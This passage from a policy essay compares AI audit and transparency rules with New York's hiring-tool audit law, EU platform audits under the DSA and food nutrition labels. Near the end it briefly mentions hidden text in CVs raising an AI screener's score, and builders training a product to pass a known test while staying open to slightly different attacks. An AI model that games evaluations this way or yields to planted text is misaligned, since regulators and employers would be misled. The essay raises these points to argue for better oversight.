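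The city did little checking of its own. New York's state comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department rarely received complaints and didn't consistently consult the city's technical experts, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

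The department has since promised better procedures, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has also become more aggressive in general, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). In September the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws the department enforces, but the penalties it describes were imposed under other laws.

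Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools the law covers for jobs in the city, though human recruiters may be no fairer. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Connecticut drew on the law for its own, which takes effect in October 2027 and requires notices but not bias audits.

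The fixed formula is worth copying, despite its faults. It let Gerchick and colleagues combine 116 audits by 11 auditors into one dataset, which nobody could do with the test results that frontier developers publish. They recommend that future laws also require version numbers, permanent copies of old reports and a public archive run by the enforcing agency. The formula suits hiring because a tool either selects an applicant or doesn't, but there is no equally simple count for whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon.

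Null compliance could easily recur in AI law. California's SB 53 applies above a threshold of computing power that usually only the developer can measure, so a developer with no published framework may be either exempt or breaking the law. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems by requiring developers to register even the systems they consider exempt.

Local Law 144 also put the audit duty on the employer, at the end of the value chain. The city can regulate local employers, but not software vendors based elsewhere. Employers and their auditors therefore typically had no direct access to the vendor's model or training data. Illinois has the opposite problem because its auditors will examine the developer but not the products that others build on its models. A yearly audit would also go out of date faster for a hosted model than for older hiring software.

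### Europe's platform audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), companies can't privately decide that they are exempt, because online platforms and search engines must publish how many European users they have. The European Commission designates those with at least 45 million a month as "very large". It named the first 19 in April 2023. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025.

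Very large services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of illegal content. Each year they must pay an independent auditor to check whether they have met these and other duties. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the service has a month to adopt them or to justify its refusal and say what it will do instead. The public version of the audit report can omit confidential information, but regulators receive the full text.

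The first reports, published in late 2024, were less informative than this design suggests. The DSA doesn't set a measurable standard for an effective safeguard, so the auditors, mostly large accounting firms, judged platforms partly against benchmarks that the platforms had supplied. No authority had to approve the auditors' plans in advance, whereas DORA requires such approval for its tests of banks. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones that most interested readers. The overall opinions revealed little, because a platform gets a negative opinion whether it has one negative conclusion or 20.

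The reports were also slow. They covered a period that began in August 2023, so readers learned of some practices about 15 months later. That delay may be acceptable for a platform's complaints procedure, but a developer can release and withdraw a model in less time.

The DSA also lets outside researchers who meet its conditions collect publicly accessible data from platforms, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025, they have also been able to request internal data for research on risks to society. A national regulator checks the researchers' independence from commercial interests, their funding and their data security, and then orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

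The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's paid blue ticks deceived users, that its advertising archive lacked essential details such as who had paid, and that X had obstructed researchers. X's terms had barred them from automatically collecting even public posts. X has challenged the decision in court. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve its advertising archive.

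These cases show that disclosure duties can have consequences when a regulator has the staff and powers to pursue them. They are weaker evidence that the audits have consequences. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the reports can't have prompted the case. The investigation took two years, which is again too slow to deal with a fault in a model that developers may replace within months.

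Several parts of the DSA would work well for AI. A public list of covered developers would prevent null compliance, and Illinois could have required developers to adopt their auditors' recommendations or explain why not. Having a regulator vet independent evaluators would help them even more. Developers choose their own evaluators under the Code of Practice, but the DSA doesn't let platforms use expected criticism as a reason to turn down a researcher.

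The right to collect public data is less useful for studying AI models than for studying social media. Posts on X already exist for researchers to collect, but a model produces answers only when someone prompts it. Evaluators therefore need a safe harbour for their tests and usually money for computing. A regulator could grant both, but it would have to order the developer to run a service for the evaluator rather than just hand over files.

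### Nutrition labels

Advocates of AI transparency often propose "nutrition labels" for models or datasets. American food labels list the amounts of calories, fat, sodium and other nutrients in a standard format, so shoppers can quickly compare two cereals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also test the figures by analysing a mixture of 12 packages taken from different cases. A product breaks the rules if it contains over 20% more calories or sodium than its label states.

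However, the agencies rarely do such tests. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* draws on a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling to argue that food labelling has a large enforcement gap. In random samples in 1994, the FDA found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, later abandoned random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. The 48% figure doesn't show how often calorie counts are wrong, because it is old and concerns two vitamins that can break down in storage. The agencies can't easily measure errors in calorie counts without random sampling.

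Private lawsuits fill only part of this gap. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a false food label, although some sue under state laws. Competitors can sue under a federal law against deceptive claims. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained very little of either juice, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola.

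Despite weak enforcement, labels seem to have had some effect. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled 60 studies of food labelling, including menu labels and symbols on the front of packets. Labels reduced people's intake of calories by about 7% and of fat by about 11%. Producers also changed their recipes, cutting sodium by about 9% and artificial trans fat by about 64%, though these two figures come from only four and three studies respectively. Labels had no clear effect on producers' use of several other ingredients.

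Trans fat was unusually well suited to labeling because it had a bad reputation, shoppers could find it on one line of the label, and producers could use other oils instead. Labeling also was not the only measure against it, since the FDA later effectively banned its main source.

Since 2023, American food makers have had to label sesame as an allergen and keep traces of it out of products that don't list it. Some bakeries found it easier to add a little sesame to their bread and declare it. Their labels were accurate, but people with allergies had fewer products to choose from, the opposite of the intended effect. A warning like Google's, that training data "may include" copyrighted material, works in a similar way. It protects the developer whether or not the data contains copyrighted material, and gives the developer no reason to remove any.

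Food labelling's standard units, prescribed test method and stated margin of error would transfer best to AI. The builder of the screening product could publish how often hidden text in a CV raises a score by more than five points, along with the number of tries and the version tested. The builder can reduce this fault, as food makers can reduce trans fat, and an employer could use the figure to compare two products. The share of copyrighted text in the training data would be a poor choice for a label if no good model can be built without such text.

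Checking an AI label would be harder than checking a cereal label, even for an agency willing to take random samples. A laboratory can buy the same cereal as everyone else and measure its sodium. An evaluator can't be sure of getting the same model as an employer, and can't reliably work out from the model's answers what data its developer used. Once a label depends on a test, a builder can also train its product to pass that test while leaving it open to slightly different attacks. Regulators would have to keep some of the test CVs secret and replace them regularly, which would make an AI label more expensive to maintain.
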